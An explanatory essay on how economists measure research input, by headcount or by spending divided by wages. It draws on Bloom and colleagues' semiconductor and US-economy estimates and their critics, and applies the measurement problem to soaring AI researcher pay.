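# Counting AI research input: number of researchers or research spending divided by wages

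## What counts as research input, and why the unit matters

Research input, which economists also call research effort, is the quantity of resources used to find new ideas over a given period. Productivity is output divided by input, so we need to measure research input to tell whether research is becoming more or less productive. Some economists count researchers, while others divide research spending by a wage, which gives the number of people the money could hire. The two methods give broadly similar answers in American data since 1960. They can differ widely in artificial intelligence, because researchers' pay has soared since 2025, and a laboratory that spends six times as much on its researchers may have only twice as many.

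### The idea production function

Both methods feed the same equation. An idea production function relates the rate of new ideas to research input and to the ideas already found. In its simplest form, as Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, set it out, it reads:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × research input

"Technology" can be the productivity of a whole economy, the number of transistors on a chip, or the yield of a cornfield. Ideas have no natural unit, so Bloom and colleagues choose one for which a constant flow of new ideas produces constant percentage growth in the technology. Research productivity is then that percentage growth divided by the amount of research input. If 100 researchers raise the efficiency of some technology by 10% a year, their research productivity is 0.1% per researcher per year.

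Research productivity can't be observed directly, so economists calculate it from measured progress and measured input. Any error in input therefore causes an opposite error in productivity. An economist who overstates the annual growth of input by five percentage points will find research productivity falling about five points a year faster than it really did. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) gives American figures for 1968 to 2019 that show how the input measure affects the result. The number of researchers grew by 2.10% a year, while research spending divided by the average research wage grew by 2.45%. With progress measured as new patent applications relative to patents in force, research productivity fell by 1.29% a year using the number of researchers and by 1.63% using the spending measure. Both calculations use the same patent data, so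 the difference in productivity comes entirely from the difference in input.

The choice of measure matters more in AI, where growth is faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the "return to research" in AI by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how fast the computing power needed to reach a given capability shrinks) by the growth rate of research effort. It cites an estimate that efficiency triples every year, and estimates of annual staff growth at leading AI companies that range from a doubling to a tripling. If staff were the whole of research effort, the return would be about 1.6 (the logarithm of three over the logarithm of two) if staff doubled each year, and 1.0 if they tripled. In the paper's model, AI progress can keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human labour only if the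 product of three factors, one of which is this return, exceeds one. A disagreement over how to count research input therefore leads to a disagreement of the same proportion over the size of that product, and so over how close AI is to the threshold.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) write the growth rate of technology as θ × A^(−β) × I^λ, where A is the level of technology, I is research input and θ is a constant. A positive β means that progress gets harder as technology advances. A λ below one means that doubling the input in a given year less than doubles the progress, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work. Bloom and colleagues set λ to one in their main calculations, partly because spending already corrects for the lower ability of additional researchers, who earn less and so add less to the total. How well this correction works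 depends on whose wage the spending is divided by.

### Counting people

Headcount is the number of people doing research, with each person counted as one regardless of skill or pay. The OECD's *Frascati Manual* (2015), the international standard for research statistics, defines researchers as "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge". It classifies people by the work they do, regardless of job title, degree or seniority. A manager who plans the scientific side of a project therefore counts as a researcher, while someone employed as a researcher who does a technician's work on a project counts as a technician for that project.

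Job titles can be a very poor guide to who does research. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, used a survey that asks American graduates what they mainly do at work. In a third of science and engineering occupations, fewer than 40% of respondents named research or development. Figures for AI companies are usually even less precise because they cover all employees, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that the number of employees does not necessarily reflect the number of researchers.

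A full-time equivalent adjusts headcount for the share of working time each person spends on research. A professor who splits the year equally between teaching and research counts as half. The OECD manual recommends collecting both headcount and full-time equivalents, because counting only people whose main job is research understates research effort, while counting everyone who does any research overstates it. By convention, nobody can exceed one full-time equivalent in a year, so an engineer who works eighty-hour weeks at an AI company counts the same as a colleague who works forty. The measure also doesn't adjust for ability, so a brilliant engineer counts the same as a mediocre one.

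### Turning money into people

Research spending includes some inputs that a count of researchers misses. Nominal research spending is the money spent on research in a given year, at that year's prices. Dividing it by a deflator, which is a price or wage series, converts it into a quantity. When the deflator is a wage, the result is wage-deflated spending, which Bloom and colleagues call the effective number of researchers. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, explains it as the number of scientists an industry could employ if it spent its entire research budget on hiring them. This is higher than the number actually employed because research budgets also pay for equipment and materials.

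Which measure of research input makes sense depends on what one thinks goes into making ideas. In labour-only models, which Growiec and colleagues say make up most of the literature on research and growth, the only input is researchers' work. The natural measure is then the number of researchers, perhaps adjusted for ability, and spending is an indirect measure. In "lab equipment" models, the input is spending itself, the part of the economy's output that pays for people, instruments and materials.

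It may seem odd to divide by a wage in a model where the input is not people. Bloom and colleagues justify it as follows. Let new ideas per year equal α × R, where R is research spending in units of the economy's output. Divide both sides by the level of technology, A, then multiply and divide by the wage, w:

growth rate of technology = (α × w/A) × (R/w)

When an economy grows steadily, wages (w) rise in proportion to technology (A), so w/A stays constant. If population is also constant and research spending (R) is a fixed share of output, R/w stays constant too. Research effort and the growth rate are then both constant, so measured research productivity is constant. If we divided the growth rate by R alone, research productivity would appear to fall forever, only because a richer economy spends more on everything.

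Using Clancy's numbers, suppose American scientists earned $20,000 in 1950 and $80,000 in 2000, after inflation, and an industry's research budget rose from $20 million to $80 million. Dividing the budget by the wage gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the budget goes on pay, the industry employs 500 scientists in both years, but the other half buys four times as much equipment in 2000. Dividing by wages does not count that equipment as extra input, on the reasoning that scientists in a richer economy would have better equipment anyway. The test is whether a constant effective number of researchers, with this better equipment, can sustain the same percentage growth. By Bloom and colleagues' estimate, semiconductor research failed this test, since effort on this measure rose 18-fold while chips kept improving at the same rate.

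It matters a great deal for AI that the wage in this derivation is the general wage of the economy. Bloom and colleagues use the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, and they regard output per person as an equally valid deflator. Neither series is the price of a researcher. In the labour-only case, they argue instead that dividing research spending by an average wage recovers the effective quantity of researchers, which requires the price of a researcher. As long as researchers' pay keeps pace with that of other graduates, an economist can use one series for both purposes without noticing the difference.

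Growiec and colleagues object to both kinds of model. They treat research capital (laboratories, telescopes, computers) as a stock built up over years and find that it complements researchers' labour, so a shortage of one holds back the other. Research capital grew by 3.4% a year over the period they studied, compared with 2.1% for researchers. If a model leaves out research capital, this mismatch looks like a change in research productivity. *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, attributes at least 77% of the growth of ideas since the early 1960s to inputs other than labour. In AI research, experimental compute (the computing power used for research runs) is also a large non-labour input. The following example leaves it out and considers only pay.

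### A laboratory in two years

A hypothetical laboratory has 100 researchers who earn $300,000 each. A year later it has 200, who earn an average of $900,000. Over the same year, the general graduate wage rises by 5%, from $100,000 to $105,000.

| Measure of research input | Year 1 | Year 2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 100 | 200 | 2 times |
| Wage bill, no deflator | $30 million | $180 million | 6 times |
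| Wage bill ÷ general graduate wage | 300 | 1,714 | 5.7 times |
| Wage bill ÷ the laboratory's own average pay | 100 | 200 | 2 times |

Suppose the laboratory's technology improves twice as fast in the second year as in the first. Research productivity is then unchanged if input is measured by headcount, but falls by 65% if input is measured by spending divided by the graduate wage.

The last row of the table matches the first because average pay is the wage bill divided by headcount, so deflating a wage bill by the average pay of the same people gives their headcount. This holds for any laboratory and any distribution of salaries. If the laboratory hires one more person for $100 million, its wage bill rises to $280 million and its average pay to about $1.39 million, and dividing the first by the second gives 201, the new headcount.

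Dividing a whole research budget, rather than just the wage bill, by the average research wage gives headcount divided by labour's share of the budget. Growiec and colleagues divide American research spending by this wage, and their measure grows 0.35% a year faster than their count of researchers. This small gap probably arises because non-labour spending grew somewhat faster than total pay, and it is not evidence about whether researchers became more able.

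Ekerdt and Wu model a researcher's pay as ability multiplied by a wage per unit of ability, which they call the efficiency wage rate. Average pay therefore includes average ability, so dividing spending by average pay cancels out the ability that spending was supposed to capture. The right deflator is the wage per unit of ability or, equivalently, a constant-quality wage, which tracks the pay of a researcher of fixed ability over time. Dividing spending by that wage gives quality-adjusted labour, the number of researchers multiplied by their average ability. However, Ekerdt and Wu note that nobody can calculate the efficiency wage from average pay without already knowing average ability.

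### Skill or price

The graduate wage in the third row of the table avoids this circularity because it comes from outside the laboratory, but it makes the measure depend on relative pay. Spending divided by a general wage always equals headcount multiplied by the ratio of researchers' pay to that wage. In the example, headcount doubles and this ratio rises by a factor of 2.86, which gives the 5.7 in the table. Treating the whole 5.7 as growth in research input assumes that the average researcher at the laboratory became almost three times as good in a year.

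Higher wages may partly reflect greater talent. A laboratory that triples its average pay may be hiring much stronger people, since it would presumably pay less if it could find the same ability for less. But it may also be paying more for the same ability because rivals are bidding for the same few people. Economists use the term "rent" for pay above what is needed to keep someone in an occupation, and rent adds to spending without adding to research. The argument that wages correct for talent works best within a single year, when someone earning twice a colleague's salary is plausibly worth more to the employer. It does not carry over to a general rise in pay from one year to the next. Erdil and colleagues add that doubling spending on a large research effort does not necessarily double the effective input, and that even dividing by wages may not account for marginal researchers being less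 productive than the average one.

Headcount can also overstate growth in research input. Suppose the laboratory had to hire less skilled people for its second hundred researchers, while competition pushed up everyone's pay. If average pay tripled but the price of a fixed level of skill rose fourfold, average skill must have fallen by a quarter. True input then grew only 1.5 times, although headcount doubled.

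A similar dilution seems to have happened in American research as a whole. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, while their number grew more than sixfold, so research input measured in units of ability only about tripled. They infer this from a model, based largely on the spread of earnings and on what people earned when they moved in and out of research. In their estimates, most of the decline comes from the expansion of college education, which would also have lowered the average ability of graduates and so held down graduate wages. Bloom and colleagues disagree with them about whether deflating by graduate wages accounts for the depletion of talent. They say it does, though they concede in a footnote that the deflator could be affected in this way, and report that deflating by output per person gives similar results. On balance,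 Ekerdt and Wu have the stronger argument, at least about what the deflator can correct for.

In a 2026 supplement, Ekerdt and Wu compared their count of American researchers with Bloom and colleagues' series, which divides research spending by wages, and found the two consistent. This supports the data more than the method, because a fall in ability that also lowered graduate pay would make both series equally wrong.

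In AI the two series diverge, and which is more accurate depends on how much of the rise in pay reflects greater skill and how much reflects a higher price for the same skill. To separate the two in the imaginary laboratory, we would need to know what the original hundred researchers earn in the second year. Suppose they are no better at their jobs but now earn $600,000 each. The price of fixed skill has then doubled. The newcomers must average $1.2 million, so each counts as two of the original staff, and research input has risen from 100 to 300, provided that the newcomers' extra pay reflects ability and is not partly rent.

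## Moore's Law: research spending divided by wages

The best-known calculation of effective researchers concerns computer chips. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which it did for nearly half a century. Bloom and colleagues treat this as a constant flow of new ideas that raised the density of chips by 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. (This rate is continuously compounded and equals a 41% increase from one year to the next.) Because they treat progress as constant, any increase in research input lowers research productivity by the same factor, so their result depends entirely on how they measured input.

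### Which firms and whose wages

Bloom and colleagues collected the research budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment from around the world, mostly from Compustat, a database of public companies' accounts. The list includes Intel, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Samsung. It also includes once well-known companies such as Fairchild, because leaving them out would understate early research and overstate its later growth. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the total in 1971.

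Conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba do research on many things besides chips, so Bloom and colleagues estimated their spending on chip research from the share of their American patents that fell in the semiconductor class. The "broad" measure makes this adjustment only for conglomerates and counts the whole research budget of a specialist such as Intel. The "narrow" measure applies the patent share to every firm. The two measures differ greatly for Intel, whose share of patents in semiconductors fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Some versions also halve the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms that make memory chips or chips for televisions and cars.

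They then divided the total by the mean personal income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, taken from the Current Population Survey, a US government household survey. For years before 1991, the series covers men with four or more years of college. It includes lawyers and bank managers as well as engineers, and it covers only Americans, although some of the budgets belong to Japanese and Korean companies. If engineers in Seoul cost less than graduates in California, the calculation underestimates how many people Samsung's budget paid for.

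On the baseline measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year. It halved about every ten years. Had it stayed constant, chip density would have been growing 18 times as fast by the end of the period as at the start. Other choices of firms give very different figures:

| Research counted | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Annual rate |
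|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| Narrow, conglomerates at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% |
| Broad, conglomerates at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% |

All six rows use the same wage, so the range comes entirely from whose research is included. The figures for Intel and AMD are high because Intel was a small company in 1971 and most of its growth came from gaining a larger share of the industry, which makes them a poor guide to the effort behind Moore's Law. Measuring AI research through OpenAI and Anthropic alone would carry the same risk, since neither company existed before 2015.

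Another worry is that chip research now has other aims, such as saving energy. Clancy calculates in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that, for research productivity to have stayed constant, the share of semiconductor research aimed at fitting more transistors onto a chip would have had to fall from 100% to about 5%, which seems far too large a change. The narrow measure, which tries to exclude unrelated research, still shows an eightfold decline in productivity.

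Which research counts as relevant can determine whether measured research productivity rises or falls. When Bloom and colleagues counted only research on breeding and engineering better cotton plants, research effort rose 10.6-fold between 1969 and 2009 and productivity fell by 3.4% a year. When they added research on pesticides and other crop protection, effort rose only 1.7-fold and productivity rose by 1.3% a year. For corn, soybeans and wheat, productivity fell under both definitions.

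### The American economy as a whole

For the whole United States, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain. For spending, they used national investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also covers software, books, music and films. They divided this by the same graduate income series, which they extended back into the 1930s by assuming that graduate pay moved with GDP per person.

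Effort measured this way has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. Most of the decline comes from the rise in effort, and slower productivity growth accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

They also calculated effective researchers for thousands of publicly traded American companies, using growth in sales, employment or market value as a rough measure of innovation. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms, by about 10% a year on average. Clancy reports that Boeing and Hünermund did the same for German and Chinese firms and found declines in both countries, steeper in China. In Japan, Miyagawa and Ishikawa found that productivity growth per effective researcher rose in some manufacturing industries and fell in others, and the overall decline was not statistically significant.

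### Why they divide by a wage

Bloom and colleagues' full derivation uses a lab-equipment model, in which research takes up part of the economy's general output. It begins with a standard production function:

Y = K^θ × (A × L)^(1−θ)

Here Y is the economy's output, K is its physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the fixed number of workers, and θ is a constant between zero and one. People can consume the output, invest it in physical capital, or spend it on research. Research spending of R produces α × R new ideas per year, where α is a constant.

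The production function can be rearranged into a more useful form:

Y = (K/Y)^(θ/(1−θ)) × A × L

In an economy that grows steadily, capital keeps pace with output, so K/Y stays constant and output per worker rises in proportion to technology. Now let s be the share of output that goes to research, so that R = s × Y. Substituting this into α × R and dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

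growth rate = [α × (K/Y)^(θ/(1−θ))] × [s × L]

The level of technology cancels out because a more advanced economy has more output to spend on research, which exactly offsets the larger number of new ideas it needs for the same percentage growth. The first bracket is research productivity, which stays constant when growth is steady. The second is research effort, which is the share of output devoted to research multiplied by the number of workers.

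Statistics on an industry's research normally give its spending, R. Dividing R by the wage, w, gives a measure proportional to research effort, s × L. This is because workers in this model receive a constant fraction, c, of output per worker, so w = c × Y/L and R/w = (s × L)/c. Dividing R by output per worker would give s × L itself, which is why Bloom and colleagues accept GDP per person as an alternative deflator.

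Suppose that an economy with a fixed population grows by 2% a year after inflation, that prices rise by 3% a year, and that research always takes 3% of output. Research has not become harder in this economy, because the same number of people sustain the same growth rate by devoting the same share of their output to research. Without a deflator, however, research spending rises by 5% a year, and research productivity appears to halve every 14 years. Dividing spending by consumer prices removes the inflation but leaves the 2% real growth, so productivity still appears to halve every 35 years. Dividing it by wages, which also rise by 5% a year, correctly shows no change in productivity.

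Consumer prices are the right deflator for deciding whether research is worth its cost, because they show how many ordinary goods and services society gives up for it. But a rise in that cost does not by itself mean that a fixed population would struggle to keep technology growing.

Applying this measure to a single industry requires one more assumption, because the model describes an economy with only one product. Bloom and colleagues rely on growth models in which the number of products grows as fast as the population. In those models, dividing each product's research spending by the economy-wide wage still gives the right measure of research effort.

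### Whether spending accounts for talent

Bloom and colleagues suggest that spending may be a better measure than a count of researchers even where both are available, because weaker recruits earn less and so add less to spending. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers earning $100,000 each and hires another 100 who are half as able and earn $50,000 each. Headcount doubles, but the wage bill rises only from $10 million to $15 million. Dividing the new wage bill by the original wage of $100,000 gives 150 effective researchers, which is correct in units of the original staff's ability.

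This works because the deflator stayed at the price of a fixed amount of ability. Graduates' average income may not. Let the researchers' total ability be H and let the laboratory pay p for each unit of it. Let graduates in general have an average ability of g and earn q per unit. Then:

wage bill ÷ graduate wage = (p × H) ÷ (q × g)

The result is proportional to H only if p/q and g both stay constant. The ratio p/q changes if research pay rises relative to other graduate pay for the same ability, which can happen when spending grows faster than the supply of researchers. The value of g changes if the average ability of graduates changes.

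In the example, suppose universities expand during the same years and the average graduate becomes 20% less able. Average graduate pay then falls to $80,000, while the price of ability stays the same. Dividing $15 million by $80,000 gives 188 effective researchers instead of 150. If research pay per unit of ability also rises by half, the figure is 281, although the laboratory's staff and their abilities have not changed.

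American data suggest that this weighting had little effect on the national total. *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) compares its spending measure with the number of full-time-equivalent researchers in the United States since 1950 and finds the two series very similar. If weaker recruits had lowered researchers' pay relative to other graduates' pay, the spending measure should have grown noticeably more slowly than the count. However, a parallel fall in graduates' ability or higher spending on equipment and software could have offset this effect.

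Bloom and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that their result is robust. The similarity is good evidence that measuring research input by full-time equivalents instead of spending would not change their conclusion about the American economy.

### The caveat about graduate pay

Bloom and colleagues recognise that as more people attend college, the average graduate may become less able, so their deflator may understate the rise in the wage of a graduate of constant quality. A deflator that rises too slowly makes effective research effort appear to rise too fast, which overstates the fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues mistakenly write that it would "overstate the rise in research productivity".

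The reversed phrase is in a footnote to the 2017 working paper, and it remains in the 2019 appendix to the published article. The appendix does correct a similar slip in the same passage, where the working paper had referred to large "increases" in research productivity instead of decreases. The direction matters because it shows that this bias works in favour of the paper's main conclusion. The appendix's own calculations confirm it, since a faster-growing deflator makes the decline smaller:

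| Deflator | Annual fall in research productivity, chips | Annual fall, US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Income of male graduates | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| The same series, growing one point a year faster | 5.8% | 4.1% |
| GDP per person | 5.6% | 4.4% |

An extra point of wage growth each year takes one point off the growth of effort, so the result in the middle row largely follows from the assumption. Bloom and colleagues call the one-point adjustment coarse and don't derive it from data on ability, so it might not be enough. It looks reasonable next to Ekerdt and Wu's estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, or 1.2% a year. If the ability of graduates in general fell at that rate, correcting for it would reduce the decline in chip research productivity to about 5.6% a year.

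For the decline in chip research productivity to disappear, the price of a fixed amount of ability would have had to rise 6.8% a year faster than graduate pay for 43 years, ending up 18 times higher relative to it. No plausible fall in the quality of graduates could produce this, so the objection could change the estimated size of the decline but not the conclusion that chip research became less productive.

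GDP per person avoids the problem of who goes to college, but it isn't a constant-quality wage either. For instance, it rises when more people take jobs, even if nobody's pay changes. The gap between the first and last rows implies that GDP per person grew about 1.2% a year faster than male graduates' income between 1971 and 2014. By 2014, the two deflators, which are equally valid in theory, differed by a factor of about 1.7. Chip research effort rose 18-fold when spending was divided by male graduates' income and roughly 11-fold when it was divided by GDP per person. The choice of firms produces a much wider range.

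Errors of this size matter little over four decades of 6.8% annual decline, but they would matter more over two or three years. In AI, researchers' pay can also diverge from other graduates' pay by far more than one percentage point in a year.

### Duplicated work

The power of research input in the idea production function, λ, may be below one, partly because researchers duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues set λ to one in their main results, arguing that spending already corrects for weaker recruits, that there is no consensus on the right value, and that a lower λ would change only the size of the decline in research productivity. Some economists think λ could even exceed one because researchers learn from each other. At λ = 3/4, which Bloom and colleagues test in an appendix, a 6.8% annual decline becomes about 5.1%. Halving the growth of effort, which they regard as an extreme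 adjustment, would still leave a decline of 3.4%.

The argument from pay may account for weaker recruits, but it doesn't account for duplicated work. Two equally able teams that unknowingly run the same experiment both draw full salaries but make only one discovery between them. The argument about the size of the decline is much stronger, because effort in these cases rose so much that productivity still falls for almost any positive λ.

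Bloom and colleagues also expect duplication to be less serious when research expands gradually, but they accept that it could matter if a field tried to double its research in a single year. American research as a whole never grew nearly that fast in the decades they study. The leading AI companies are estimated to at least double their staff every year, so setting λ to one is harder to justify for them.

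### Disputes about the result

Some critics accept the measure of research input but object to the measure of progress. *Must-Read*, a short commentary from the American research organisation Equitable Growth, calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the natural baseline. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as they were in the early 1970s, and the next doubling adds 32 million times as many transistors as the first. On this view, it would not be surprising if the next doubling took 25 times as many researchers.

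Chip density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. The number of transistors added to a chip each year per effective researcher therefore rose more than 150,000-fold, while research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it fell 18-fold. Both figures use the same spending and the same wage, so the difference comes from how output is measured.

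Clancy replies that standard growth models do assume that a fixed amount of real research resources produces a fixed number of new ideas, but still allow exponential growth because those resources improve as the economy advances. Clancy adds that people have come to expect steady percentage growth, and that it is worth knowing whether maintaining it takes more effort. Bloom and colleagues similarly concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper.

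Patent data pose a more direct challenge. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) matched American patents to US Census Bureau records on private-sector firms from 1977 to 2021. They measured research productivity as patents granted per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending, dating each patent by its application. By 2012–2016 this ratio had risen to about 1.5 times its 1977–1981 level. Research also produced more patents per dollar that later inventors cited, and more "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones.

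Fort and colleagues also estimated how a firm's patents respond when it spends more on research. A 10% increase in research spending was associated with about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6% more by the 2010s. Official research surveys focus on large manufacturers, so Fort and colleagues repeated the analysis using pay at research laboratories, pay at professional and management offices, and firms' total pay. Patents' response to extra input was flat or rising on almost all of these measures. These are correlations within firms, and a good year could raise both a firm's research budget and its patents. To explain the rise in the response, the effect of such good years would have to grow steadily over the decades.

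None of these measures is a count of researchers. Fort and colleagues divided both research spending and payroll by consumer prices, partly because dividing by skilled workers' wages would remove any increase in skill that higher pay reflects. It would also remove pay increases unrelated to skill. Because research pay has risen faster than inflation, their choice works against their conclusion by making the rise in patents per unit of input smaller. Growiec and colleagues estimate that the average American research wage rose about 0.85% a year in real terms. If Fort and colleagues had divided by a wage that grew at this rate, patents per unit of input would have roughly doubled instead of rising 1.5-fold.

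Fort and colleagues plotted their own measure of research spending, deflated by consumer prices, against growth in sales per worker. Spending roughly tripled while growth stayed fairly flat, the same pattern that Bloom and colleagues describe. Fort and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about ideas only when they replaced growth with patents, so the deflator can't explain the disagreement.

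The result also depends on which firms are included. With the same deflator, publicly traded companies produced fewer patents per research dollar at the end of the period than at the start. The increase appears only in the full population of firms, where small companies and firms outside manufacturing have become more important. Bloom and colleagues' firm-level results cover only publicly traded companies, so they may be too pessimistic about American research. Their estimates for chips and for the whole economy don't depend on that sample.

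Growiec and colleagues' American figures for 1968 to 2019 provide the clearest comparison, because they measure output as well as input in two ways. The table gives annual changes in research productivity:

| Research input | Output: new patent applications | Output: applications relative to patents in force |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | +1.09% | −1.29% |
| Research spending ÷ research wage | +0.74% | −1.63% |

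Using research spending divided by wages instead of the number of researchers lowers the result by about a third of a percentage point. Using new patents relative to the existing stock instead of the number of new patents lowers it by about 2.4 points and turns an increase into a decline.

The appropriate measure of research output depends on how much the average patent improves technology. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that improves technology by a constant percentage. If the average patent still does that, rising patents per researcher contradict their claim that ideas are getting harder to find. If the average patent now improves technology by a smaller percentage than it used to, patents per researcher can rise even as growth becomes harder to sustain.

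Fort and colleagues found that when a firm's stock of patents grew ten percentage points faster, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and 3.7 points faster between 2012 and 2017. The link between patents and growth has strengthened, but the predicted gain depends on the *percentage* growth of the stock, so a firm with 1,000 patents needs ten times as many new ones as a firm with 100 for the same gain. They acknowledge that a larger flow of patents doesn't guarantee faster growth in the stock.

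A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, written about an earlier version of the study, sides with Fort and colleagues and attributes slow growth to markets. It cites research showing that productive firms no longer gain market share from less productive ones as they once did. It also reports that the stock market value of an average patent has fallen, which could mean either that firms struggle to profit from good ideas or that the ideas have become less valuable. Neither explanation changes the calculation that American growth now requires much more research spending relative to wages, but the critics have a good case that both weaken the inference that ideas themselves have become scarce.

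Growiec and colleagues raise the only objection that centrally concerns how research input is measured. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between research capital and researchers of 0.7 to 0.8, which means that extra researchers are a poor replacement for missing equipment. Once they account for both inputs, the remaining productivity fluctuates around a constant level instead of falling. Their main estimates use patent applications as output, which favours a more optimistic result, but alternative estimates using breakthrough patents and an adjusted measure of total factor productivity largely agree. On their account, researchers have become harder to equip, and dividing the whole budget by a single wage can't distinguish a shortage of equipment from a shortage of ideas.

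## US federal research money: when spending raises scientists' pay

Research budgets can also grow faster than the supply of researchers. Employers then compete for people who are already qualified, and some of the extra money goes to higher pay instead of more research. Economists have studied this mainly through government funding, because governments sometimes raise research spending sharply for reasons largely unrelated to the supply of scientists, such as a military build-up.

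### Goolsbee's estimate

The best-known estimate comes from *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee 1998), which compares federal research spending with the pay of scientists and engineers in the Current Population Survey, the household survey that also supplies the graduate wage used for semiconductors. Goolsbee expected a large part of any increase in federal money to go into higher wages, because most research spending is salaries and the number of researchers responds only weakly to pay.

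Federal spending raised pay significantly, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely tied to defence. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), a magazine account of the study, gives its period as 1968 to 1994 and adds that mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained, but not mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work. A general boom in engineering would presumably have raised pay in both groups, so the contrast is evidence that federal spending caused the increase.

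Federal research spending rose by 11% as a fraction of GDP between 1980 and 1984, during the defence build-up, according to Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. If total spending on physicists had also risen by 11%, it would have paid for only 4.5% more physicists at the higher wage. This figure is rough because private companies and universities also employ physicists with their own money.

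Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effectiveness of research policy may be 30 to 50% too high because they ignore the rise in wages. Read literally, this means a policy that adds 100 units of research appears to add 130 to 150, so 23 to 33% of the apparent effect is higher pay. Later accounts sometimes make the result sound larger. Forbes ASAP reports that most of the money went into salaries. Thomson and Jensen (2010), in *The Effects of Public Subsidies on R&D Employment*, write at one point that earlier studies may overestimate the effect by as much as 50%. At another, they write that wage inflation may account for as much as 50% of the estimates. The second claim is larger, because only a third of an estimate that is 50% too high is error.

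Higher pay also affects employers who receive no federal money. Goolsbee's example is a computer manufacturer that has to pay more for electrical engineers because the government is spending more on them. If pay rises by 10% and the manufacturer's research payroll stays the same, it must employ 9% fewer engineers. Thomson and Jensen point out that this makes comparisons between firms misleading. A subsidised firm may grow relative to an unsubsidised one by hiring away its staff, and the comparison will not show a wage increase that both firms pay.

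Some of the extra pay may have paid for better researchers. Thomson and Jensen note that no existing study observes the skills of individual research workers, so none can rule this out.

### How a larger wage bill divides between people and pay

Romer starts from the identity that spending on researchers equals their number multiplied by their average wage. If the number of researchers is fixed, a subsidy raises wages in proportion and adds no research. Individual firms can expand only by taking staff from other firms.

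More generally, the outcome depends on the supply elasticity of researchers, e, which is the percentage rise in their number when their pay rises by 1%. With N for the number of researchers, w for their pay and c for a constant, supply is:

N = c × w^e

The wage bill, B, is then:

B = N × w = c × w^(1+e)

Taking logarithms shows how an increase in the wage bill divides:

change in log w = [1/(1+e)] × change in log B

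change in log N = [e/(1+e)] × change in log B

If e is 0.5, a third of the increase in the wage bill goes to hiring more researchers and two thirds to raising pay. When the wage bill doubles, the number of researchers rises by 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)) and pay rises by 59% (a factor of 2^(2/3)). The one-third and two-thirds shares are measured in logarithms because the wage bill is the number of researchers multiplied by their pay (1.26 × 1.59 ≈ 2).

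| Supply elasticity (e) | Increase in researchers when the wage bill doubles | Increase in pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% |
| 5 | 78% | 12% |

This derivation assumes that newcomers are as able as existing staff. It also treats w as researchers' pay relative to pay in other occupations, because if everyone's pay doubled, nobody would have a new reason to become a researcher.

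The elasticity also depends on who is hiring. A laboratory can double its staff by offering somewhat more than its rivals, so the supply it faces is very elastic. To grow, a whole field has to train people, bring them from abroad or persuade them to leave other kinds of work. An elasticity estimated from one company's hiring would greatly overstate how many researchers the field could gain from the same increase in pay.

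### Three deflators for the same budget

Suppose a field has 100 equally able researchers who earn $100,000 each. Its wage bill doubles from $10 million to $20 million, and with an elasticity of 0.5 it ends up with 126 researchers earning about $159,000. Pay in the rest of the economy doesn't change. The true increase in research input is 26%, but the measured increase depends on the deflator:

| Deflator | Rise in deflator | Measured input (initially 100) | Error when the field's pay outruns the rest |
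|---|---|---|---|
| Economy-wide graduate pay | 0% | 200 | Too high |
| National research price index, with a 10% weight on the field's pay | 5.9% | 189 | Too high, but by less |
| Researchers' own average pay | 59% | 126 | None if average ability is constant |

If the field's technology also improves 26% faster than before, its research productivity has not changed, but measuring research input as spending divided by graduate pay would make productivity appear to fall by 37%.

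Dividing research spending by researchers' own average pay gives the headcount, which understates research input if the field has attracted better people and overstates it if the newcomers are weaker.

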